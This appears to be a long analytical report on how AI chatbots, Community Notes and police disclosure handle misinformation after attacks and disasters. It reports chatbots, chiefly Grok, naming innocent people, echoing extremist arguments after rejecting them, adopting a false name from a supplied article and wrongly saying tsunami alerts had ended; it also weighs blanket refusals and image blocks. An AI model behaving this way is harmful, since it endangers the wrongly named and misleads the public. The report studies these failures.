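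*Norway's deadliest terrorist attack, through the eyes of AI chatbots* (Vatndal, Setty and Jacob, 2026) audits nine models' answers about the attacks of 22 July 2011, in which a far-right extremist killed 77 people in Norway. The researchers gave each model 104 prompts in Norwegian and 104 in English, and collected three responses to each prompt, for a total of 5,616. Accuracy ranged from 64 to 96 per cent. They counted wrong answers separately from refusals, broken responses and others they could not grade.

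Some models rejected a conspiracy theory and then repeated its reasoning in milder words, a pattern the researchers call "reject-then-launder". Grok, for example, wrote that "nationalist perspectives correctly identify selective application of collective blame". Several models also accepted a false claim that the attacker had never belonged to a political party. The scores are uncertain because the two AI models that graded the responses disagreed by up to 17 points, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. One grader was Grok, which was also one of the chatbots tested.

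An audit of an attack from 15 years ago can show that models fail even when facts are plentiful, but it doesn't rule out that missing facts do harm in the first minutes after an attack. Much of the failure the audit counted was also in how a model discussed extremist ideas, which is a different mistake from misnaming a suspect.

Other evidence suggests that both causes are real. According to Lawfare, leading chatbots correctly identified the massacre in Bucha, Ukraine, as a Russian atrocity, but did worse on stories with little credible coverage. The Chinese model DeepSeek was the exception on Bucha, repeating the Chinese government's position despite all the reporting. Suzgun and colleagues attributed 71.5 per cent of errors to poor retrieval and only 8.2 per cent to the model overriding the evidence it retrieved with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. But most of their questions were about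 figures, dates and places, where ideology is unlikely to affect the answer.

### How to tell the causes apart

A better test would begin in the first hour of a real event. Researchers would put the same questions to the same versions of several chatbots every hour and record when the first reliable source published each answer. Errors should fall sharply soon after publication if missing facts are the main cause, but continue if the fault lies in the model.

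The questions would need to include politically charged and neutral details of the same event, such as the attacker's immigration status and the street where police arrested him. Suppose chatbots get both wrong 40 per cent of the time before the police publish the facts. If both rates fall to 5 per cent afterwards, missing facts explain most of the errors. If the rate for the street falls to 5 per cent but the rate for immigration status falls only to 30 per cent, ideology is a plausible explanation, although more false pages about immigration could produce the same result.

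To rule out web search as the cause of the chatbots' errors, researchers could switch it off, give the chatbots the confirmed facts directly, and see which errors remain. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a broadly similar experiment, in which chatbots checked claims better when they received selected evidence. However, most of the claims tested were old ones from PolitiFact, and nobody can select evidence about a breaking event until that evidence exists.

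The Bondi case suggests another test condition, in which a user gives the chatbot a convincing false article after the truth is known. Grok had the right name but switched to another when somebody supplied it. This mistake can be explained without a shortage of facts or a political bias, because a model that accepts whatever text it receives would make the same mistake about a street name.

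## How fast corrections arrive, and whether AI speeds them up

If AI helps people correct false posts as much as it helps people make them, it gives false posts little advantage. The best evidence on corrections comes from Community Notes, because X publishes every proposed note and when its status changed. Readers have to wait for somebody to write a note and then for other users to rate it.

### From the post to the note

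*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) found that half of the posts that eventually got a helpful note had one within 15.3 hours. The mean was 65.7 hours, because some notes took many days. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) found a median of 18.1 hours and a mean of 62.9 for English posts up to June 2024. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément, 2024) found a similar median, 14.3 hours, but a mean of only 15.5. That study followed each post for 36 hours, so it probably left out the slow notes that raise the other means.

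In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that the first note on a post about health took a median of 10.4 hours to appear, and the first verdict, helpful or not, took another 7.2. The split is similar for other subjects. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, found that the first note took 9.7 hours to appear, and Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found a median of 6.2 hours between the writing of a note and its helpful rating. More of the delay therefore comes before a note is written than after, at least for notes that get a verdict.

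*Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports shorter times for a later collection of health notes, with 6.1 to 7.1 hours to the first note and another 6.4 to 7.3 hours to a verdict. This collection ends only ten weeks after the earlier one but covers over 50% more posts, including some whose claims are in images or videos. The shorter times may therefore be due more to a different mix of posts than to faster volunteers.

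All these medians exclude posts that nobody corrected. In the health data, 87.9 per cent of notes never got a verdict, and X publishes only about 9 per cent of all notes, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026). A review by Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, cites research in which 91 per cent of posts with at least one proposed note never had one displayed. If those posts were included, there would be no median time to correction, because most of the posts were never corrected. Some presumably needed no correction, since contributors also propose notes on opinions and true posts.

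### How much of the audience is left

How much a 15-hour delay matters depends on how quickly a post uses up its audience. For a delay of *t* hours and a half-life of *h* hours, the calculation used for the invented market attack puts the share of views that came before the correction at

1 − 2^(−t/h)

With a half-life of 2 hours and a delay of 15.3 hours, 99.5 per cent of a post's audience sees it before the correction arrives. But according to another published figure, a post has typically reached only 80 per cent of its audience after 15 hours. Solving 2^(−15/h) = 0.2 gives a half-life of about 6.5 hours, more than three times as long.

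The two half-lives come from different kinds of posts. In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) repeatedly recorded the view counts of about 5,000 randomly chosen tweets and found a median half-life of 79.5 minutes and a mean of 131.6. In a larger sample from the same day, the median tweet had only seven views after half an hour. Renault and colleagues studied tweets that had attracted a proposed note and found that half of the retweets came in the first 5 hours and 80 per cent within 16. Later writers have quoted the 80 per cent figure as a share of the audience, but it counts retweets. Chuai and colleagues found a similar half-life for reposts, 6.25 hours, on posts that received a note.

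The table applies the formula to several half-lives.

| Half-life | Views gone after 2 hours | Views gone after 15.3 hours | Extra share of views reached by correcting at 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 minutes (views of random tweets) | 65% | Over 99.9% | 35 points |
| 2 hours | 50% | 99.5% | 49.5 points |
| 5 hours (retweets) | 24% | 88% | 64 points |
| 6.5 hours (from the 80% figure) | 19% | 80% | 61 points |

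If the half-life is short, today's notes look useless, but even a note that arrived after two hours would miss at least half the audience. With a half-life of 6.5 hours, the two-hour note would reach about four-fifths of the audience instead of one-fifth.

The formula is approximate because popular posts fade more slowly than it predicts. With a half-life of 5 hours, it predicts that 89 per cent of retweets occur in the first 16 hours, but Renault and colleagues observed 80 per cent.

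Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) give a better estimate for views in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. They tracked 40,078 posts in the spring of 2023, of which 6,757 received a helpful note. For each of these, they built a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of posts without a displayed note whose views, likes and reposts had matched those of the noted post until the note appeared. They estimated the note's effect from the difference between the post and its control afterwards.

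On average, notes cut the views a post received afterwards by 13.5 per cent and its total views by 5.5 per cent. Both percentages describe the same loss of about 160,000 views per post, so the later views must have made up 5.5/13.5, or 41 per cent, of the total. That share is much larger than either half-life implies, even though half of these notes took 23 hours or more. The same calculation for reposts gives 25 per cent, close to the figure from Renault and colleagues. Very large posts dominate these averages and may collect views for longer. So on the posts that reach most people, a typical note still arrives late, but before almost everyone has seen the post.

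In the market attack, a half-life of 6.5 hours would mean that the correction came after 62 per cent of the views, not 96.

### What a note changes

Users can still share a post after seeing a note on it. According to Renault and colleagues, X does not automatically show a post to fewer people when it gets a note, so any fall in the post's spread comes from how users react.

Users share posts much less once a note is displayed on them. Slaughter and colleagues found that later reposts fell by 46.1 per cent, and Chuai and colleagues, who matched posts with and without displayed notes, found a fall of 61.2 per cent. Renault and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above the threshold for display with posts whose notes scored just below it, and found a fall of 49.1 per cent. These methods have different weaknesses, so their similar results are good evidence that the notes themselves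 cause much of the fall.

Notes reduce a post's total reposts by much less, between about 12 and 16 per cent in the same studies, because most of the sharing happens before a note appears. In the data from Slaughter and colleagues, the fastest quarter of notes, which appeared within 12 hours, reduced total reposts by 24.9 per cent. The slowest quarter, which appeared after 47 hours or more, reduced them by 0.1 per cent, and later views rose, perhaps because the note drew attention to an old post.

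Early notes also seem to work better on the sharing that remains. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of their study, found that notes displayed 4 to 8 hours after a post cut later reposts by 68.0 per cent, compared with 46.1 per cent for notes displayed after 20 to 24 hours. In a simulation in the 2026 version, total reposts fall by 52.3 per cent if every note appears at the second hour. The half-life formula gives nearly the same answer. With a half-life of 6.25 hours, 80 per cent of reposts are still to come after two hours, and cutting those by 61.2 per cent lowers the total by 49 per cent.

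It is unclear whether notes work better or worse on fabricated pictures than on text. Slaughter and colleagues found larger effects on posts with images or videos, and some of the largest were on posts where the note writer had said the media was altered. In the draft of their paper, Chuai and colleagues also reported larger effects on posts with media, but in the final version they reported smaller ones. Neither team reports a separate result for breaking events.

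### AI-written notes

On health posts, the wait for a first note is 10.4 hours, longer than the 7.2 hours that rating takes. Fu and colleagues built an AI system that searches for evidence and drafts a health note in under two minutes on average. If it removed the whole wait for a first note and rating still took 7.2 hours, the verdict would come after 7.2 hours instead of 17.6. If a post's remaining audience halves every 6.5 hours, the share of its audience still to come when the verdict arrives would rise from 15 to 46 per cent. If it halves every 2 hours, that share would rise from 0.2 to 8 per cent.

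X has let AI systems propose Community Notes since September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes for X's parent company, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a year later the daily number of helpful notes had grown by 86 per cent. In June 2026 the team's own AI writer produced 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that raters found helpful. When the AI writer and another writer both proposed a note on the same post, the AI writer was first 60 per cent of the time. These figures show that AI has increased the supply of notes and often proposes them first, but Miller and colleagues do not say how many hours earlier readers saw a correction.

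The AI writer can draft a note in two minutes, but it often starts hours after a post appears. X sends it feeds of posts that users have asked for notes on or have questioned in other ways, such as by asking Grok whether they are true. In the largest feed, the median post was 185 minutes old when it arrived, although a tenth arrived within nine minutes of being posted. In the smallest feed, for posts with the most requests, the median age was ten hours.

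*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) found further disadvantages to AI notes starting late. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the researchers' AI system wrote 1,614 notes on real posts, which they compared with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. Individual raters preferred the AI notes. Among politically moderate raters, the average rating was about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. But X displayed only 13.07 per cent of the AI notes, compared with 18.02 per cent of the human ones. The AI notes that were displayed also took longer to appear, 7.38 hours compared with 5.90, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Where a post had both kinds of note, the human one had come first in 66 per cent of cases and had collected more ratings.

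The AI notes did especially well on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources already exist. They had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Breaking events combine both difficulties, because the sources don't exist yet and some of the pictures may be AI-generated. Miller and colleagues similarly write that human notes often do well on rapidly changing subjects.

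Combining people and AI on each note has been even slower. Since February 2026 X has offered *collaborative notes*, which Grok drafts and then revises using contributors' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues found in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) that by May only 1.8 per cent of these notes had reached helpful status, compared with 14.1 per cent of notes written by AI alone and 9.0 per cent of those written by people alone. The revisions improved the notes, but each new version needed new ratings, and most people who had rated the first version did not return to rate the second. About three-quarters of collaborative notes were on posts that had no other note, so the material may also have been harder.

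AI does better in offline tests. Fu and colleagues report that their system's notes beat human ones in 89.6 per cent of comparisons, but the judge was an AI model, and raters had already rejected half of the human notes in the test. Wu and colleagues also used AI models as judges, to test human notes that the crowd had rated helpful. Only 73 per cent passed for relevance, accuracy and usefulness. They conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accurate writing. If so, AI could help a wrong correction get approved as easily as a right one.

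### Why ratings take so long

X makes a new note wait partly by design. Its main algorithm estimates how helpful raters find a note beyond what their usual generosity and political leanings would predict. Laprevotte shows that the algorithm then pulls this average towards zero, as if about nine imaginary raters had each given the note no credit. If *r* is the average and *k* the number of real ratings, the score is approximately

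r × k / (k + 9)

and the note needs a score of at least 0.40. With 50 ratings, an average of 0.47 is enough. With 10 ratings, the average has to be 0.76, so a note in its first minutes needs near-unanimous support. About a third of the unpublished notes that had passed every other test were waiting only for more ratings of the same quality. Many will wait forever, because 44 per cent of the older ones received no further ratings from established contributors after their first day.

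Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong on eight measures as that of several notes X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule published 35,945 additional notes, but it displayed the notes that both systems accepted only 0.9 hours earlier at the median. If a post's remaining audience halves every 6.5 hours, displaying a note after 14.4 hours instead of the current 15.3 would increase the share of the audience that sees it by about two percentage points. The replay had to assume that people would have rated the same notes at the same times under the new rule.

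The imaginary raters are there to make it harder for a small group to get a note published by rating it together. In the first hour after an attack, such a group might be trying to add a false correction to an accurate post. Making notes easier to publish saves time but increases that risk.

More AI drafts could make the shortage of raters worse. To avoid this, X's AI writer skips posts that are unlikely to get a helpful note and deletes its own notes when early ratings are poor. Its notes received 22 per cent of all ratings and made up 52 per cent of helpful notes. Earlier drafts may also attract ratings faster, since Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that notes written soon after a post took less time to be rated helpful. That is only a correlation, and popular posts probably attract both writers and raters sooner.

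### Replies after six minutes

Users often object to a misleading post long before anyone writes a note. Zhang and colleagues collected 2.2 million replies to 1,841 misleading posts and trained a classifier to find those that disputed the post with a reason or evidence. The first such reply came after a median of six minutes, and in 99.4 per cent of cases it came before the first note. By the time a typical first note appeared, the median post had about 15 of these replies.

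The six-minute figure is probably too low, because the classifier sometimes mistakes ordinary replies for corrections. Judging by its reported accuracy on a test set of 100 replies, it wrongly flags about 7 per cent of them. If a post gets 15 ordinary replies in its first minutes, there is roughly a 64 per cent chance that at least one is flagged by mistake. When Zhang and colleagues counted only replies that linked to a fact-checking site, about half of those replies came before the first note. The classifier also counts attempted corrections that are themselves wrong. In the market attack, it could count a reply that rejected one innocent man as the attacker but named another.

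Even so, the gap between minutes and hours is too large for these errors to explain. Someone often posts a useful objection early, but most readers never see it because it is one reply among hundreds. The slow part is deciding which objection should appear under the post. AI might help by collecting the evidence in early replies and offering it to note writers, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but raters would still have to approve the notes.

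Many users now ask Grok instead of waiting for a note. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify. X displayed a note on only 968 of them, or 3.3 per cent, and only 55 of those notes were visible before a user first asked Grok about the post. This comparison slightly overstates Grok's advantage, because Grok judged many of the posts to be true, and true posts need no correction. A fast answer also helps only if it is right, and after the Bondi shooting Grok's answers spread the false name of the bystander.

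X displays only Community Notes that call a post misleading, so a note cannot appear under a real photograph or video to confirm that it is real. Contributors still wrote notes supporting 1,557 of the posts in *Fact-check?*. When people wrongly dismiss real footage as AI-generated, notes can correct only the posts that dismiss it.

### Watermarks and classifiers

Pictures from some AI generators carry evidence of their origin. Google's SynthID, the watermark in the fake picture of Maduro in custody, slightly alters an image's pixels as the generator produces it. Google's software can check for this pattern in seconds.

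A positive watermark check shows that the company's tools made or edited the file, but the scene may still be real, because someone may have used the tools to brighten a genuine photograph. A negative result proves very little, since the picture may come from a generator that adds no watermark, or from another event years ago. Suppose AI pictures account for a quarter of false posts in a crisis and half of them carry a detectable watermark. The check would then catch one false post in eight, and would miss all the typed rumours and recycled clips.

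The watermark check on the picture of the elderly couple in Paris had another limit, which was that it could not establish whether anyone had robbed such a couple. The check takes only seconds, but the first dated correction did not come until the next morning. Somebody had to notice the picture, decide it was worth checking and write an article.

Software for detecting AI video without a watermark did little better than guessing on realistic crisis clips, so it is a poor basis for a fast correction. Classifiers are more useful for choosing which posts people should look at. The one that Miller and colleagues use passes on only 17 per cent of the posts in X's largest feed, but these include about three-quarters of the feed's posts that received a helpful note written by people. A newsroom could use similar software to pick out posts worth checking in the first hour, even if it cannot identify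 which are false.

### Liverpool and Southport

No correction tool can supply a fact that only the police have. Shortly after 6 p.m. on 26 May 2025, a man drove his car into a crowd at Liverpool FC's victory parade, injuring more than 130 people. Within about two hours, Merseyside Police announced the arrest of a 53-year-old white British man from the Liverpool area. After the Southport stabbings ten months earlier, the same force had taken more than five and a half hours to give the suspect's age and home village, and about seven and a half hours to say where he was born.

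The Liverpool announcement contradicted the claim that the driver was an immigrant, though it did not stop people from making it. No riots followed, so many people regard Liverpool as evidence that early disclosure works, and it probably did help. The announcement did not require AI, and it came hours before a typical Community Note would have appeared.

According to Stockwell, 40 per cent of the speculation about an immigrant driver came from inauthentic accounts. Without the total number of posts or their times, we cannot tell from this figure whether the police announcement worked. Suppose 1,000 accounts were speculating, 200 of them inauthentic, and the announcement persuaded 500 of the sincere ones to stop. The inauthentic share would rise from 20 to 40 per cent without any new fake accounts. A high share could equally mean that engagement farmers were unusually active from the start.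 Either way, people who post for money have little reason to stop when the police publish a fact, as long as the false claim still draws views.

Liverpool and Southport differed in much more than the timing of the police statements. The Southport attacker murdered three children, whereas nobody died in Liverpool. The Southport suspect was 17, so the law restricted what police could publish, while the Liverpool driver was an adult. Thousands of people were at the Liverpool parade, many of them filming. By 2025, courts had jailed hundreds of people for the 2024 riots, which may have discouraged others from rioting. Police also knew what a long silence could lead to.

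The most important difference is what the police could announce. In Liverpool, they described the suspect as white British, which directly refuted the rumour. In Southport, the suspect's birthplace refuted the story about the boat, but people hostile to immigrants could still point to his parents, who came from Rwanda. An earlier announcement in Southport would have left less time for the false name to spread, but it might not have prevented the riots.

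Disclosure could also become less effective if police revealed a suspect's origin only when it was likely to calm people. Suppose 80 per cent of suspects in such cases are British-born, and police quickly announce the origin of nine in ten of those but only one in ten of the others. After an attack with no announcement, the chance that the suspect was born abroad would be 69 per cent, compared with 20 per cent before anyone knew whether police would make one. Police silence would then make the rumour more believable. To avoid this, police would have to publish the same details just as early in every case, even when they confirm the rumour.

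## Whether AI models should behave differently during breaking events

AI developers decide how their models behave before police release a suspect's name. A chatbot could decline to repeat an unconfirmed name, and an image generator could refuse to depict the arrest. Such rules would also block some accurate answers and harmless pictures, and someone would have to decide when they apply.

### What the developers' rules cover now

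OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, ban deceit, fraud, spam and impersonation. They also ban using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", which would cover a realistic picture of a captured president. They contain no rule about crises or breaking events, though they separately restrict political campaigning and forbid using OpenAI's services to produce campaign messages at scale.

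OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. A user therefore shouldn't have to ask for accuracy during a crisis. But these defaults don't specify what a truthful answer should contain when nobody knows the facts. OpenAI also acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully match the Spec.

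xAI, the company behind Grok, now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. Its acceptable use policy (SpaceXSI, 2026) bans deceptive impersonation, portraying a person in a false light, fabricating evidence and removing watermarks, but it has no rule about breaking events either. The bans apply to what users do with Grok, so they would not have stopped Grok from naming an innocent man after Charlie Kirk's killing.

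Anthropic's revised usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives at the start of a conversation, is more relevant to a question about an attack. In *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic instructs the model to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after May 2026 that it cannot check without a search, much as English police respond when a reporter offers them a name. The model is also told to point users to web search.

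That prompt has no special rule for breaking events, but it applies only to some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that chats with search turned on use other versions, which the company does not publish. Outsiders therefore cannot check the instructions that would govern most useful answers about an attack that happened an hour earlier.

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, as revised in December 2024, bans impersonation and hiding a work's AI origin when the aim is to deceive. It allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work.

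Most of these bans depend on the user's purpose, which a model can rarely determine. The man who made the picture of Maduro in custody asked for a grainy photograph and gave no sign of how he would use it. On an ordinary day, the same request might produce an illustration that fools nobody. A rule for breaking events would let a model treat a request as riskier because of when it arrives, without inferring the user's intent.

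### A warning over every answer

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute want chatbots to display a pop-up warning during an unfolding incident that users cannot rely on the results, according to The Independent. They cite two errors by Grok, which said a genuine Metropolitan Police video of a protest was fake, a claim that got two million views, and said a deepfake image of the Bondi shooting was authentic. Horton adds that the researchers want AI companies to be more open about chatbots' limits during a live crisis.

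A warning is easy to add and does not require anyone to decide which claims are true, but people may ignore it. In the label experiments described earlier, a label that mentioned only AI did little to stop people sharing a post. People will also soon get used to a pop-up that appears on every answer. There is little direct evidence on whether such warnings work. In a submission to the Meta Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, Stockwell (2025) writes that the effectiveness of different responses needs more research.

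A general warning could also do harm if people heed it, because it does not identify which answers are wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers about an attack, 80 right and 20 wrong, and the warning makes readers disbelieve a quarter of the right answers and a quarter of the wrong ones. It would prevent five false beliefs but make readers doubt 20 true answers.

Grok's error about the police video was to express too much doubt. The video was real, and Grok should have said that the police had published it themselves. A pop-up telling people not to trust the answer might have helped, but an instruction to be more cautious about footage could have made the error more likely.

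Warnings also get separated from answers when people share screenshots of chatbots. A screenshot may leave out the pop-up warning, just as screenshots of the article about Bondi's invented hero left out the broken links around it. Uncertainty is harder to crop out when it is in the same sentence as the claim.

### The time of the newest source

A time stamp lets the reader see that a chatbot's answer may be out of date. A useful answer would give both the time of the search and the time of the newest source it relied on. If the stamp shows only when the answer was written, an answer written twelve hours after the event from an article published in the first hour will make old information look new.

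This matters most when people have to act on the answer. During the Pacific tsunami alerts of July 2025, Grok wrongly told users that the authorities had cancelled them, according to Beaty. Somebody who believed it might have stayed near the beach. When asked whether an alert is still in force, a chatbot should give the warning centre's latest notice, with its time and a link, and should never infer from news reports that the danger has passed. Chatbots may also go on repeating an expired alarm if there is no dated notice ending it. Beaty urges authorities to announce the all-clear as deliberately as the original warning, which would help prevent this error too.

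Developers can already give a model dated facts about a recent event. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 includes a note about the company's suspension of two models in June 2026, which happened after Opus 5's training data ends. The note includes the dates and instructions to confirm the events if asked and to search for newer information when possible, since things may have changed. A developer could write a similar note about an earthquake within minutes. But somebody would have to choose and check the facts, and a mistake would reach every user who asked.

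### What counts as confirmed

People who spread false names often claim that the police have confirmed them, as in the false posts about Southport and Bend. This makes confirmed facts harder to separate from reports. A chatbot should therefore treat a police statement as official only when it finds the statement on the force's own channels or in a report by a newsroom that received it directly.

Agreement between newsrooms is weaker evidence when they rely on the same source. Suppose each newsroom has a one-in-ten chance of getting an early report wrong. If three newsrooms reach the same conclusion from independent evidence, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 per cent. If all three copied one news agency, it is still 10 per cent. A chatbot that finds the same name in 20 articles needs to check whether they all cite the same source.

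Officials can also be wrong, as when Israel's prime minister wrongly described the bystander at Bondi as Jewish. It is therefore better for a model to write "police say" than to state the claim as fact, even when police are the best source available. Attribution also makes the answer easier to correct later.

### When to name a suspect

A stricter test makes sense for names. A chatbot could withhold a suspect's name until police, prosecutors or a court have released it, or until several newsrooms have reported it from separate sources. Naming the wrong person can put someone innocent in danger, and most users lose little by waiting a few hours for the correct name.

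After the Bend school shooting, a chatbot that waited for official confirmation would have been at most a day behind the *Washington Post* and would have had no reason to repeat the false name from X.

Southport is a harder case because the legal restriction kept the suspect's real name from the public for three days. A chatbot following the rule would have had no name to offer then, while users could find a false one in seconds. It could still have helped by explaining that the law prevented police from naming a suspect under 18, which would have given people a reason for the silence other than a cover-up.

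The rule should cover more than suspects, because after Bondi Grok gave the wrong name for a hero, which a rule about suspects would have allowed. It should also cover photographs. Users searching for the younger Bondi gunman had the right name but found a different man who shared it, so a chatbot should not match a name to a social media profile even after police release the name. But if police or an employer has ruled a person out, the chatbot should report that at once. Waiting for the real suspect's name would have left the deputy in Wichita under suspicion for longer.

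Anthropic already uses a similar rule for medicine. It tells Claude Opus 5 in its prompt that when a user asks how much of an over-the-counter medicine to give a child and the model cannot find the product's label, it should not give a number from memory and should refer the user to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. The model withholds only the detail that could do serious harm and still helps with the rest of the question. AI models could treat a suspect's name the same way during a breaking event.

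### One question at hour one and hour twelve

In the invented market attack, suppose someone asks why an asylum seeker stabbed people at the market. The question contains an unconfirmed claim. At three o'clock, an hour after the attack, a good answer might read:

> Police have not said who the attacker is or where he comes from, so nobody has confirmed that he is an asylum seeker. Posts making that claim appeared before police had arrested anyone, and I found no evidence for it. At 2:40 p.m. police said they had arrested one man after an attack at the market. They have not given a motive. I searched at 3:00 p.m. The police force's website should have the next update.

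At two o'clock the next morning, twelve hours after the attack, the police have released the man's age and home town but not his name:

> Police have not given a motive or said whether the man they arrested is an asylum seeker. At 5:00 p.m. on Saturday they said he is 34 and lives in the town. They have not named him, which is normal in England before a charge. The clear picture of a face that is circulating comes from an AI tool that filled in a blurred video, so it does not show what he looks like. I searched at 2:00 a.m. on Sunday and found no newer police statement.

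Both answers start with the mistake in the question, because a reader in a hurry may stop after one sentence. The answer at hour twelve states the man's age without hedging, since it is no longer in doubt. It can explain the sharpened face only if someone has compared that face with the original video by then.

These answers also address the worry that hedging obscures verified facts. A chatbot that applied "reports are conflicting" to every claim would make the arrest and the suspect's age seem as doubtful as the rumours. After prosecutors charge the man at hour 22, the same phrase would be false, and it would help anyone who wanted to deny the police account. The chatbot should stop hedging each claim once a reliable source settles it, regardless of how many hours have passed.

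Some failures are not caused by missing facts, and a time stamp would not prevent them. EU DisinfoLab promoted a webinar arguing that, even when plenty of facts are available, chatbots can condemn an attack and then excuse the ideology behind it.

### When a chatbot declines

A chatbot that declines to discuss the event won't spread false claims about it, but its users may turn to a less reliable source. Suppose a chatbot would mislead 200 of every 1,000 people who ask about an attack. If it declines to answer, half of them give up and the other 500 turn to social media. Declining then reduces the number misled only if social media would mislead fewer than 40 per cent of those 500. In NPR's test of foreign propaganda, chatbots left fewer falsehoods unchallenged than search engines did, so sending users elsewhere could easily increase the number misled.

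Published audits may discourage developers from letting chatbots decline to answer, even when declining would be right. Because NewsGuard counts a non-answer as a failure, a company that wanted a good score would have its chatbot always attempt an answer. An audit of breaking events would need to give chatbots credit for saying that nobody knows the answer.

A service can also decline to answer and pass the question to a person. In Taiwan, the messaging app LINE has a chatbot that compares links with claims that fact-checkers have already examined. If it finds no match, the user can ask a person to check the message. According to Stockwell's submission, the service handled more than 230,000 submissions about possible health disinformation during the pandemic. In 2024 Meta ran a WhatsApp service for the Indian elections that combined detection software with human experts. Both are better than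 refusing alone, but a person still has to establish the facts, and the queue of questions will grow fastest just after an attack.

Once evidence about an event exists, a chatbot may do better by rebutting false claims than by declining to discuss them. Stockwell describes DebunkBot, a model that answers conspiracy theories with rebuttals tailored to the user. In a test with 2,000 people who believed at least one such theory, talking to it reduced their confidence in the theory by 20 per cent, and some of the reductions lasted up to two months. The model draws on extensive existing knowledge about each theory. No such knowledge exists an hour after an attack, so the same persuasive skill could make a wrong answer more convincing.

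### Blocking pictures of the event

Nobody needs an invented photograph of a breaking event to stay safe, so the developer of an image generator could block realistic depictions of a named event until real pictures were available. Software would compare each request with a list of current events, then check the finished image in case the request had avoided the obvious words.

Once the list included Maduro's capture, such a block would have stopped the best-known fake, because the request for it described him and the American forces. It would have been less likely to stop the picture of the elderly couple in Paris, because somebody could ask for two frightened pensioners beside police officers without mentioning France or a riot, then supply the false story in a caption. Anyone who knows about the block can leave the event out of the request in the same way, so it would mostly stop people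 who do not plan ahead.

The block would also stop many harmless requests. Suppose users ask for 1,000 realistic pictures of an event and would pass off 100 of them as real. A filter that blocks 70 per cent of requests regardless of intent would prevent 70 deceptive pictures and refuse 630 others. Some of those others would be jokes, like the clip of Maduro and Trump dancing in the Oval Office. Limiting the block to realistic images would allow cartoons but not realistic satire, which is often funny because it looks real.

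Journalists have reasons to make realistic images too. A reporter may want to reconstruct a scene, and a fact-checker may want to test whether a particular tool could have produced a suspicious picture. Developers could exempt verified newsrooms, but they would then be deciding who counts as a journalist, and would probably leave out freelancers and small outlets.

OpenAI already bans deceit and impersonation, but ChatGPT still made 33 of the 36 fake newspaper front pages in the test described earlier. Enforcing that ban for such requests would do more than adding a crisis rule that the model follows just as rarely.

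### Marks and temporary limits

If every generated image is marked, no one has to decide when a crisis has begun, and users can still make satirical images. The mark should survive editing, as the invisible watermark in the Maduro picture did. But it helps readers only if the platform checks for it and shows the result. Labels on some posts can also make unlabelled falsehoods look more credible.

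Marking genuine pictures may help more. Beaty recommends digital signatures that record when a camera took a picture and whether anyone later edited it, and he wants public agencies to publish signed images in emergencies. If the American government had signed the first real photograph of Maduro in custody, people could have distinguished it from the fakes without having to judge by his clothes. A signature cannot prove that the scene was not staged, and few witnesses to an attack will have a camera that adds one.

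Developers could also set temporary limits, such as a cap on how many realistic pictures of an event each account can make. In the earlier example, a forger using AI made 360 pictures in twelve hours, with a 97 per cent chance that at least one would go viral. A cap of 20 pictures would reduce that chance to 18 per cent (1 − 0.99^20). The cap would slow a mass producer but would not affect someone like the maker of the Maduro picture, who needed only one.

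A developer can restrict an image tool already in public use, as xAI did with Grok in January 2026. *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that xAI, after widespread criticism, announced it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. It had already limited image generation and editing the week before. A week is too slow for a breaking event, but a company could prepare the restriction in advance and switch it on when needed.

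### Who decides that a crisis has begun

A limit that starts late may miss the fakes that matter most. The first known fake of Maduro appeared within 20 minutes of the announcement, so a team that took an hour to approve a limit would have missed it. A fake can also invent the event itself, as the image of the Pentagon explosion did, and a limit that relies on a list of real events would miss it.

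Limits on AI models are easier to time when a disaster comes with an official warning. A tsunami alert or hurricane warning specifies a place and a danger, so software could start the limit automatically when the alert goes out and end it when the authorities cancel the alert. The AI videos of waves in July 2025 appeared after people received alerts on their phones, so an automatic limit could have taken effect first.

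For attacks, wars and protests, someone has to use judgement. According to Horton, the Turing researchers want the British government to set monitoring indicators and severity thresholds at which a threat requires a stronger response. Full Fact (2026) found that Britain has no clear system for resolving uncertainty in such moments and no single institution responsible for keeping reliable information visible. Publishing thresholds in advance would at least let outsiders check whether officials had followed them.

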